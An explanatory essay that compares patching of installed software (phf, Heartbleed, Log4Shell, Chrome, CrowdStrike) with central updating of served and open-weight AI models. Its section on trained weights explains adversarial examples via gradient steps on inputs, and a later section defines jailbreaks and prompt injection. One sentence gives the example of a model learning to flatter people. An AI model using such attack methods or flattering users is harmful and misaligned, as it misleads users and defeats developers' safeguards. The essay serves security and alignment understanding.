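# Updating centrally served AI models compared with patching installed software

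## How flaws in software and AI models are found and fixed

Updating software means replacing all or part of a program with a changed version after people have begun to use it. Makers update programs to add features and repair faults. Faults that let someone do things on a system that its owner has forbidden are called vulnerabilities. Traditionally, makers distributed programs as copies, on disks and later as downloads, and each copy had to be repaired separately. The copies running on machines that the maker does not control are the program's installed base. Many AI models are instead served, which means that they run on computers their provider controls and people use them over a network, through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). The provider can therefore change a served model for all its users at once.

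People who expect trouble from advanced AI often cite computer security's poor record. They argue that if ordinary programs still have holes after decades of work, a technology that its own makers understand less well should be even harder to get right. But part of that record consists of break-ins through holes for which a fix already existed. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, suspected that such holes accounted for most intrusions, though they had only anecdotal evidence. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations in 2025 fully repaired only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. If much of the trouble comes from people not installing fixes, is the record weaker evidence about AI models that their providers update centrally?

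### One flaw from birth to death

Arbaugh and colleagues tracked several flaws using the records of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that collects reports of break-ins. One flaw was in phf, a small program that came with two 1990s web servers, Apache and NCSA HTTPd, and let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. Phf inserted the visitor's input into a command that the server then ran. Its programmers had written a filter to stop visitors from adding their own commands, but the filter did not catch the newline character. Anyone who put a newline into a web address could therefore run commands on the server, usually with full administrator privileges.

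Jennifer Myers found the flaw and posted the details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 February 1996. Over the next few weeks, IBM, CERT/CC and its Australian counterpart all published instructions for correcting it. In June, somebody released a script that automated the attack, so people with little skill could carry it out. Reported intrusions began to climb steeply in August, half a year after the correction, and reports continued until November 1998. The counts include only intrusions that victims chose to report, and attackers and administrators both lose interest in old flaws, so there may have been more late intrusions than were recorded.

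Different people control different steps in finding and fixing a software flaw. The maker introduces the flaw, nearly always by accident. Anyone may discover it, and the discoverer decides whom to tell, if anyone, so the date of discovery is often impossible to know. The maker usually writes the fix, but an outsider can do so if the source code is published. For example, when David Sacerdote disclosed a flaw in a mail server in March 1997, he posted a repair with it. The maker then distributes the fix, and the owner of each machine decides whether to install it.

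*The Attack of the Clones*, a study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs, divides the response to a flaw into two delays. The patching delay runs from the flaw's disclosure to the release of a fix. It is the same for every installed copy and depends mostly on the software's maker. The deployment delay runs from the release of the fix to its installation on a given copy. It can differ between copies, and when people update the software by hand, it depends on the owners. For the flaw in phf, the patching delay was a few weeks at most, but the deployment delay exceeded two and a half years on some machines.

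Some owners install a patch late because news of it takes time to spread, or because they test it first in case it breaks something. Others think they have fixed a flaw when a vulnerable copy of the code remains on the machine. Nappa and colleagues point out that a printer driver may install its own old copy of Adobe Reader so that the customer can read the manual, and that Adobe shipped the code for playing Flash files inside several products. A user could therefore update one copy and leave another vulnerable, or reintroduce the flaw by installing old software. An attacker could then use the old copy against the updated one. In one demonstration, a harmless-looking browser add-on replaced part of the current Adobe Reader with the corresponding file from an outdated version still on the disk, and an old exploit worked again.

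For this reason, no one can observe when the last vulnerable copy disappears, and no one is in charge of this last stage. Arbaugh and colleagues count a flaw as dead once the number of exploitable systems is insignificant. They thought that administrators would never patch every machine at risk, and that many flaws reach that point only because people throw the machines away.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains that the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the problem, but applies the term more widely, to any vulnerability without a public fix. Zero-day attacks have become common. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of the security firm Mandiant, estimates that exploitation began a mean of seven days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). A few vulnerabilities that spies had exploited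 secretly for months could produce a mean like this, so it does not show that most exploitation comes before a patch. Still, slow installation can explain only some attacks, since owners cannot install a fix that does not exist.

Installing a fix solves the problem only if the fix works. Fix coverage, the share of ways to trigger a flaw that a fix blocks, can be low even in ordinary software. In *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on what software security can teach AI researchers, a security professional with more than twenty years' experience recalls testing the same organisation every year and reporting the same flaw each time, which let attackers insert a script into a web page. The correct fix was to encode the page's output so that browsers would treat a user's text as text. The developers instead kept extending a filter to block the latest attack in the tester's report, and a slightly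 different attack worked the next year. The flaw persisted even though users don't have to install fixes to a website.

### Who can change a deployed system

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes modes of deployment by whether the maker of the software also installs it. With "shrinkwrap" software, the owner installs it and must normally learn that a fix exists before installing the fix. With hosted software, such as webmail, the maker runs the program on its own computers and can deploy a fix as soon as it has one, without the public ever hearing of the flaw. AI models add further modes, because a developer can keep a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine what it does) or give them to others. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

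| Mode of deployment | Who can change a running copy | How fast a fix arrives | Whether the maker can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software, updated by hand | The owner of each machine | When the owner acts, if ever | No |
| Installed software that updates itself | The maker, unless the owner has switched updating off | When the machine next connects and, often, restarts the program | Partly: copies that are offline or have updating off stay as they are |
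| Hosted software | The provider | As soon as the provider deploys it | Yes |
| Served model | The provider | As soon as the provider deploys it, except on pinned versions | Yes |
| Model on a customer's hardware | The customer | When the customer loads the new version | Only with the customer's cooperation |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who holds a copy | When each holder chooses to switch | No |

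A pinned version is a fixed model version that a customer keeps using after newer ones appear. Businesses that have tested a product against one version want to avoid an unexpected switch to another. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists as a drawback of API access that the model can change without notice, and as a benefit of running a model locally that it stays the same. Each pinned version that a provider keeps running brings back a little of the deployment delay, although the provider still controls the machine and can withdraw the version.

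Running a model on its own machines helps a provider discover flaws sooner, as well as spread fixes sooner. The provider can monitor what passes through its API, limit how fast any one user sends requests, and block a user altogether. When someone runs a model at home, the developer doesn't see how it is used and may never learn what goes wrong. Central control also allows a rollback, in which the provider replaces a faulty version with an earlier one.

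None of this applies once a model's weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible, and notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's. A developer may publish an improved version, but people who prefer the old behaviour can keep the old file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore emphasises work before release, including tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to do harm and see how far they get. Cost limits who can run the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing 200,000 dollars or more upfront. Cost is hardly an obstacle for small models, which run on a personal computer.

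### Written code and trained weights

The flaw in phf was one character missing from a filter, which a programmer could see by opening the file. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, there is usually no faulty line to correct. Llama 3.1 405B consists of about 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at their original precision, and nobody wrote any of them by hand. A training program set them by repeatedly making slight adjustments to them all, so that the model's output came closer to the training data or to what the graders wanted. The weights behind a dangerous answer also help produce many good ones. The developer can train the model further, put filters around it, or change its system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider gives a model before the user's message). All of these shift the model's behaviour in general, so the developer then has to test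 whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has changed.

In an early comparison of vulnerabilities in ordinary software and machine-learning systems, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly and cost money or reduce performance. It advised people who disclose such flaws to focus on limiting the damage. Its view that attacks on these systems were too brittle to matter much outside the laboratory has held up less well.

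Finding the flaws, oddly, can be easier in a model than in written code. Nicholas Carlini, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, explains why this surprised him as a security specialist. To find the bugs in a compiled program, people have to hunt for them one at a time. To find errors in an image classifier, an attacker can reuse the mathematics that trained it. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model with weights θ is about an input x whose correct label is y. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss:

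θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

where η is the size of the step and ∇θ L, the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input, in the direction that raises the loss:

x ← x + η ∇x L(θ, x, y)

A classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. After a few such steps, the photograph looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

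By Carlini's count, researchers have written some nine thousand papers on adversarial examples, and they have made little progress. In a talk, he described a defence that had appeared at a leading security conference. The researchers' own attack appeared to make the classifier more accurate, when an attack should make it less accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 5 per cent. The researchers had tested the defence against one attack and treated the result as its coverage of all attacks. Carlini concedes that his field may have made the task too hard by assuming that an attacker has the entire model and can change any pixel. An attacker who can reach a served model only through its API cannot compute the gradient directly, so keeping the weights private makes a successful attack harder to find.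 He expected language models to pose another difficulty, because nobody can write a function that identifies exactly which answers explain how to build a bomb. Without such a function, a developer cannot readily check whether a defence has worked.

### Security flaws and alignment failures

So far, "flaw" has covered both security flaws and alignment failures. A security flaw lets an outsider make a system misbehave, as when a stranger tricks a model into handing over a customer's files. In an alignment failure, the system itself pursues something its developer did not intend, with no attacker involved. For example, a model may learn in training to flatter people when its developer wanted it to help them.

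Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, similarly distinguish safety from security by intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect accidental changes caused by noise on the line. An attacker could alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate changes. Their category of safety is broader than alignment because it includes ordinary bugs and biased data as well as misaligned objectives.

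Two kinds of attack on language models are near the line between security problems and alignment problems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model follows as if they came from its user. Both need an attacker and so count as security problems, but both exploit something the model failed to learn in training. Lin and colleagues note that being too trusting, which is an alignment fault, makes a model easier to manipulate by injection, and that fixing one kind of problem may create the other.

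A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. For example, a builder might estimate how long a bridge will take from how long similar bridges took. Using security as a reference class for alignment means reasoning that, because decades of attempts to make software behave only as intended have mostly failed, attempts to make AI systems behave as intended will probably go the same way. *Security Mindset* argues bluntly that securing software is probably several orders of magnitude easier than aligning an advanced AI, "and we haven't even succeeded at the former yet."

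Alignment failures require no attacker, so comparing them with security flaws requires some link between the two. Carlini argues that if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do so, it will not happen by chance either, so an attacker's success rate indicates how bad the worst case is. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* offers another link, arguing that a system smarter than its designers may find ways of reaching its goal that they never foresaw, much as a clever intruder does. But it holds that the main effort should go into designing the system so that it does not become an adversary at all, which a software company cannot do with its attackers.

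Software's security record has several causes. Programmers keep writing new flaws, defenders find some of them too late, some fixes are incomplete, and owners leave good fixes uninstalled. Only the last is a problem of distribution. The evidence in *Security Mindset* mostly concerns the other causes. Its author guesses that if someone offered a million dollars for a flaw in any sizeable program, no more than a few such programs could go a year without a payout. That could be true even if all the programs were fully up to date.

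## Heartbleed and the slow patching of installed software

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows the problem of uninstalled fixes almost in isolation. OpenSSL's developers disclosed the flaw and released a working fix on the same day, 7 April 2014. Server owners still had to install the fix, and researchers could check each server remotely to see whether they had.

### A missing length check

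OpenSSL is a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections with visitors. One of its features, Heartbeat, lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that number against the message's actual length. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes and give their length as 64 kilobytes, and the server would send back those bytes along with whatever lay next to them in its memory. That might include passwords, other visitors' data or the server's private key, the secret number with which a site proves its identity. The fix made OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length exceeds its contents.

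In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues trace the flaw to a version of OpenSSL released in March 2012, so servers had been running it for two years before anyone reported it. Ordinary websites had no use for the Heartbeat feature, which contained the flaw, but it was on by default, and administrators could turn it off only by rebuilding OpenSSL without it. Those who had put off updating and still ran an older version were safe, because it lacked the feature.

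Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many other websites, received a private warning and patched on 31 March. Google told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. The next day the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and it later alerted Finland's national cyber security centre. Once the OpenSSL developers learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to release a fixed version, which they published with a warning on 7 April. Some Linux distributions had less than a day's notice. Others, such as Ubuntu, had none, and neither did the network equipment makers Cisco and Juniper.

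Google's servers were safe seventeen days before the public heard of the flaw. The patching delay, measured from disclosure, was zero for everybody, so the difference between Google and the owner of a small web shop was the deployment delay.

### How fast owners patched

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning on 9 April. Their program sent each server an empty Heartbeat request, which a patched server ignores. A vulnerable server sends back random padding, so the researchers could identify it without reading anything private. Among the million most visited websites, they tracked those that offered encrypted (HTTPS) connections.

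The scans began two days after disclosure, so the researchers had to estimate how many sites had been vulnerable at first. Their upper limit was 55 per cent, the share that supported Heartbeat and ran server software known to use OpenSSL. Their lower limit was 24 per cent, the share that ran such software and supported newer encryption standards introduced in the same version of OpenSSL as Heartbeat. When the scans began, 11 per cent of sites were still vulnerable. Patching had nearly stopped by the end of April, and on 4 June, almost two months after disclosure, the share was 3 per cent. The true shares were probably a little higher than the scans showed, because the scanner wrongly marked some servers as safe when a test timed out.

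The biggest sites patched far faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five were still vulnerable after a day, and none after two. The most popular site still vulnerable after two days ranked 689th in the world.

Central control let a few large hosting companies, which run servers for many customers, patch thousands of machines in a day, but they did so only about two weeks after disclosure. Two days after disclosure, ten networks, nearly all belonging to such companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable HTTPS servers on the internet, though they had under 9 per cent of all HTTPS servers. Little changed for two weeks. Then, between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent, mainly because a few of these companies patched their machines.

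The researchers searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure. The first came about twenty-one and a half hours afterward, when the fix was already available. By the end of April they had counted attempts from almost 700 sources, some of which were harmless scanning services. The recordings covered only certain months and a small part of the internet, so a careful spy could have used the flaw earlier without appearing in them.

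Installing the fix stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site. To prevent this, the owner had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the file browsers use to check that the key belongs to the site) and have the old certificate revoked. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73 per cent patched within a month, but only 10 per cent replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 per cent reused the old key and so gained no protection. Nobody knows how many keys attackers took, so some owners may not have needed to replace theirs. But owners could not tell whether their keys had been stolen, and patching faster would have helped only by shortening the time in which keys could leak.

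### Telling the owners

Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether direct warnings would help. They looked up an email contact for each network that still had vulnerable servers and randomly divided the contacts into two groups. On 28 April, they emailed each contact in the first group a list of the network's vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide. They sent the second group the same email on 7 May.

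Just before the second mailing, 39.5 per cent of the first group had patched at least one machine on their list, compared with 26.8 per cent of those who had not yet heard from the researchers, a relative increase of 47 per cent. After the second mailing the other group caught up, and both levelled off at around 57 per cent. These figures can overstate how much was patched, since a contact with a thousand vulnerable machines counted as having responded after fixing one.

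The operators who did not respond probably already knew about Heartbleed, which had been in the news for weeks. All seventeen operators who filled in a short survey said they had known about the flaw and had already acted on it. When asked why some machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control those machines directly or that their own scans had missed them. Seventeen volunteers cannot represent thousands of operators, but their answers suggest that the email was useful mainly for its list of vulnerable machines.

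### Old copies and shared code

Researchers can test a web server from outside, but not a document reader or a browser, because these programs don't accept incoming connections. To study such programs, Nappa and colleagues used data that Symantec's security products had collected from 8.4 million Windows machines over five years. The data showed which program files had appeared on each machine and when, so the researchers could see when a fixed version replaced a vulnerable one. They tracked vulnerabilities dating from 2008 to 2012 in ten programs, including Firefox, Word, Adobe Reader and Flash Player.

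The makers of these programs were mostly prompt. For 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities, patching began within a week before or after disclosure. Users were slower, and their speed depended heavily on who they were and which program they were updating. Nappa and colleagues guessed people's occupations from the other software on their machines and measured how long each group took to patch half of its vulnerable copies.

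| Median days to patch half of the vulnerable machines | All ten programs | Firefox | Adobe Reader | Flash Player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 45 | 36 | 188 | 247 |
| Professionals | 30 | 25 | 103 | 201 |
| Software developers | 24 | 23 | 68 | 114 |
| Security analysts | 18 | 13 | 27 | 51 |

Even the security analysts, a group of only 369, took seven weeks to patch half of their copies of Flash. The medians also leave out updates that never reached half of the vulnerable machines during the study. By the end of 2012, fewer than half of the vulnerable copies of Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, had been patched for any of its flaws, including those from 2008. Across the ten programs, only 26 per cent of updates reached 95 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The data did not record when people uninstalled a program, so some machines that seemed unpatched may no longer have had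 it, though the researchers doubted that this made much difference. Silent updates spread faster than those that needed the user's help.

For 54 of the vulnerabilities, Nappa and colleagues could also date the first known exploit. In the median case, users had patched at most 14 per cent of the vulnerable machines by that date. The figure is a maximum because records of exploits tend to lag behind their first use. The sample is small, and unpatched machines may have had other protection, such as antivirus software. Still, an attacker with a newly published exploit could usually expect most of the affected machines to remain vulnerable.

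Shared code makes slow patching worse, because one flaw then needs several patches. Eighty of the vulnerabilities were in code shared by two of the programs. The two patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. During that gap, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the patched program, see which check the maker added, and construct an input that fails the check to use against the program that is still unpatched. One flaw from 2011 affected both Flash Player and the Flash code inside Adobe Reader. Patching of Reader began six days after patching of Flash, and in that time an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the Flash patch and used it against Reader.

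A flaw can remain exploitable much longer in forgotten copies of the software. Nappa and colleagues describe a user whose browser has the latest Flash plug-in but whose video player relies on an old installation of Adobe Air, a system for running web programs on the desktop. Air has its own Flash library. If the user opens a malicious video, Windows passes it to the video player, and the attack succeeds through the old library. At that time, a typical Windows user had to keep track of 14 separate update mechanisms to stay fully patched.

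Log4Shell, discovered in December 2021, caused the same difficulty on a far larger scale. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker who got a program to record certain text could make Log4j fetch and run code of the attacker's choosing. Log4j came inside thousands of other software packages, so most owners of affected systems had never decided to install it, and the maker of each package had to issue an update.

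The American government made Log4Shell the first case for its new Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts. The panel interviewed nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and its *CSRB Review* reports that many companies could not quickly find out where they had the vulnerable code. The panel called the flaw "endemic" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". Only half of that decade has passed, so this is still a forecast. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the panel also found attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted, so the persistence of a flaw is a poor measure of the harm it does. Even so, one federal department needed 33,000 hours to clean up, roughly sixteen years of full-time work for one person.

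### The record in 2026

More than a decade after Heartbleed, organisations are still slow to install even the most urgent fixes, and on some measures they have become slower. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations repaired only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on the government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to resolve one of these flaws completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Exploiting vulnerabilities also became the most common way into an organisation for the first time in the nineteen years of Verizon's reports, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches.

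According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch in a year rose from 11 to 16, based on data from more than 13,000 organisations. Each flaw can be present on thousands of machines, and an organisation that misses a few of those machines has not fully repaired the flaw.

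Counting individual copies gives a less gloomy result. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security firm Qualys gave Verizon on over a billion repairs. Four weeks after a flaw appeared on the government's list, organisations had fixed 65 per cent of the copies that Qualys tracked, down from 73 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent, or 47 million copies, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

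Organisations fixed more vulnerable copies in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number needing repair had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth could reflect Qualys watching more machines, a possibility Abbasi does not discuss. He concludes that organisations should automate patching, and Qualys sells tools for doing so. He also quotes Verizon's suggestion, which doesn't depend on Qualys's commercial interest, that there may be a "speed of light" for patching. This is a limit on how fast any organisation can patch while people must assess each fix, approve it and wait for a permitted time to install it.

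### Why owners leave fixes uninstalled

Organisations impose these approvals and waiting periods because updates sometimes break things. A bad update may make a hospital's systems fail that afternoon, while leaving a vulnerability unpatched for another month will probably cause no harm. VulnCheck (2026), a firm that tracks attacks, found that by the end of 2025 attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities published that year. Delaying a randomly chosen patch is therefore usually harmless, but an administrator who installs every patch immediately will eventually cause an outage. However, nobody can be sure in advance which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit.

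News of attacks can persuade owners to patch. An earlier study, summarised by Nappa and colleagues, found that owners patched a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL in two waves. The first followed the flaw's disclosure, and the second came only after somebody released a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that exploited it.

Other owners would patch their devices but cannot do so on their own. In late April 2014, Durumeric and colleagues found nearly 590,000 vulnerable servers, of which 56 per cent were embedded devices (machines with built-in computers, such as printers and cameras). They excluded these devices from their notification experiment because the administrators probably could not patch many of them. The affected products included firewalls, security cameras, network storage drives and a till system for pizza restaurants. Before a camera's owner can patch it, the manufacturer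 has to release an update for that model containing the corrected OpenSSL library. The owner then has to learn of the update and install it.

Some manufacturers never issue a patch, because they have stopped supporting the product. The device may keep working for years, and its owner may see no reason to replace it. In the first half of 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive about unsupported equipment at the edge of networks, such as firewalls and routers, which attackers can reach directly from the internet.

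The number of fixes is also growing. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study for VulnCheck, that new entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Some of these came from AI systems that search code for flaws. Flaws with evidence of exploitation rose by only 10 per cent, so most of the extra work was on flaws that attackers had not used. Garrity cautions that evidence of attacks often emerges months or years later.

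In June 2026, CISA (2026) directed US federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if it is in an exposed system and attackers are already exploiting it, can exploit it automatically and can use it to take full control (Smith, 2026). The directive gave agencies 180 days, until early December 2026, to begin meeting the new deadlines. The three-day limit is far shorter than the 43 days that the median organisation took in 2025.

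### Attacks that come before the fix

Even a three-day limit would not protect owners who are attacked before a patch exists. Mandiant's estimates suggest that such attacks have become more common. The mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It had fallen to minus one day by 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, the figure Kutscher reports. A few long-running secret attacks may account for part of the fall, but the change since 2018 is large.

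In 2025, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, calculates that attackers had exploited 29 per cent of them on or before the day they entered the CVE list, up from 24 per cent in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23 per cent of 495 vulnerabilities. These figures show a persistent problem but no clear trend.

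The date of a CVE entry is only a proxy for the date of the fix. A vendor may release a patch some days before the flaw is catalogued, so an owner who installed it promptly could have been safe, and Garrity warns that not all of these cases were zero-days. Attackers may also appear to have started later than they did, if the earliest attacks on a flaw are never discovered.

For most of the remaining flaws, owners seem to have had plenty of time. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. An organisation that finished patching within 43 days of publication would have fixed more than half of the flaws before the first known attack. Mandiant's figure of minus seven days is much lower, which makes sense given the cases each firm looks at. Mandiant investigates break-ins for its clients, including many by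 spies. VulnCheck collects reports from anywhere, and a third of its cases in early 2026 were in software for managing websites, mostly add-ons for the publishing program WordPress.

Criminals who can buy or find zero-days also use them. VulnCheck linked only a small number of new vulnerabilities to ransomware attacks in 2025, in which criminals lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Of those vulnerabilities, 56 per cent were discovered because somebody was already exploiting them.

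None of these counts shows what share of victims a faster update would have saved. If spies used a flaw against three embassies before the patch was released, and criminals used it against three thousand companies afterward, VulnCheck's figures would include it once, as a flaw exploited early. Faster installation would have protected the companies but not the embassies, no matter who controlled their machines, because there was no patch to install yet.

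## Central updating of ordinary software in Chrome, SharePoint and CrowdStrike

Many programs update themselves or run on their makers' machines, so the makers can change them centrally without waiting for owners to install fixes, much as a provider updates a served model. Central updating has shortened the delay in deploying fixes, but it has also let a single mistake reach millions of machines or expose every customer of a service.

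### Silent updates in Chrome

Google released its Chrome browser in 2008 with an automatic updater that checked Google's servers for a new version every five hours, even when the browser was closed. The updater downloaded and installed any new version in the background, and the user got it the next time the browser started. Early versions of Chrome had no setting to turn this off.

*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared Chrome with three other browsers. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and he and Frei used logs from Google's web servers, which record the version number a browser sends with each page request. For 21 days after each release, they calculated what share of a browser's daily users had the new version. The table gives the best result among each browser's four latest releases.

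| Browser | How an update reached the user in early 2009 | Users on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | The browser installed it unasked and applied it at the next start | 97% |
| Firefox | The browser downloaded it, then asked the user to accept it with one click and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Apple's system updater, which checked once a day at most, asked the user to install it, often along with other updates | 53% |
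| Opera | The browser checked once a week and sent the user to a website to install it from scratch, which took about ten decisions | 24% |

These shares include only people who already had the same major version. The Firefox 3 share excludes people still using Firefox 2, so the share of all users with the newest software was lower. Internet Explorer is missing because it did not report its minor version number.

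People choose their browsers, so the update mechanisms alone may not explain the differences. Chrome was only months old, and its first users may have been unusually keen on new software. Two releases of Safari make a fairer comparison, since they had much the same users. Safari 3.1.1 reached 53 per cent of users in three weeks, but Safari 3.2.1 reached 33 per cent. For the later release, Apple had begun to require a recent version of its operating system with recent patches.

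Firefox was slightly ahead of Chrome for the first five days. Duebendorfer and Frei thought this was probably because Firefox checked for updates often and pressed users to restart. Chrome didn't notify users of the update, so someone who never closed the browser could keep using the old version for weeks after the new one was on the disk. They suggested that this explained part of the 3 per cent of Chrome copies that had not updated. Other copies ran on computers that restored the same old software at every start, as in some internet cafés, or behind firewalls that blocked the updater. Some users of every browser kept using old versions. *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010) followed the decline of 44 outdated versions, some for as long as 600 days, and found a long tail of people who put off updating.

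### Chrome's patch gap

The 97 per cent figure is now seventeen years old. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) describes how Google has since sped up Chrome's releases, but gives no newer figure for the share of users who are up to date. Restarting is still a weak point. Chrome prepares updates in the background, but users typically have to restart the browser before the fixes protect them (TechRepublic, *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities*).

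Google has put much of its effort into shortening the time before a fix reaches users. Chrome's source code is mostly public, so attackers can see a fix as soon as a programmer adds it and work out the flaw before users have the new version. Google calls this delay the patch gap. Computer Weekly reported that the gap averaged 35 days before Google began issuing fixes every fortnight, and had fallen to 15 days by the time Google switched to weekly fixes in 2023. Google expected the weekly schedule to save another 3.5 days on average. A fix finished at a random moment waits an average of seven days for a fortnightly release and 3.5 days for a weekly one.

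By the same arithmetic, two releases a week would save only another day and three-quarters. Google is nevertheless testing that schedule, because AI systems are finding many more flaws. TechRepublic reported that Google received more bug reports from outsiders in March 2026 than in all of 2025. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for 25 August lists 327 security fixes in one release. The 27 October release contained 52 more, and Google credits a researcher at Anthropic, working with that company's model Claude, with finding two of the most serious flaws.

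Google is also trying to remove the need to restart. Android Enterprise Community's *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise security AI integration and dynamic patching* describes a system that would replace parts of the browser one at a time while it runs. Chrome consists of several cooperating programs, one of which draws web pages, so the updater could swap an old part for a new one without closing the rest. If this works, most updates would no longer depend on the user.

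Even so, a fix would not reach everyone at once, partly because Google deliberately releases updates gradually. A faulty update sent to every copy at once could break them all within hours. Both the August and October notices say that the release will reach users over "the coming days/weeks". In 2009, Google's servers already announced each update to only some of the browsers that checked for one, so that Google could control how fast it spread. In August 2026, Google released Chrome 153 for Android to "a small percentage of users" before offering it more widely (Google, 2026). *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that such early releases are meant to improve quality.

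### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The update was for Falcon, a product that monitors business computers for intrusions. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the entire machine. This part loads early during startup so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early.

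CrowdStrike distributed two kinds of update for Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own computers, then to volunteers and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing patterns of suspicious behaviour, so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. These files were not released in stages, and customers could not delay them.

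CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of Falcon released that February, which introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months, because the tests and the first four patterns of this type accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a specific value in that field. The tool that checked such files before release was also built for 21 values, so it let the file through. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the missing value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Heartbleed also came from a missing check that let a program read beyond its data.

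CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows machines that ran a recent version of Falcon and were online during those 78 minutes could receive it. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines were still recovering the next day.

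Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had, because a computer that crashes while starting can't easily download a correction. Someone had to start each affected machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. Microsoft published scripts to help and assigned hundreds of engineers to the work. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike counted about 99 per cent as many Windows machines online as before the update. The count normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so nearly all the machines were probably working again by then.

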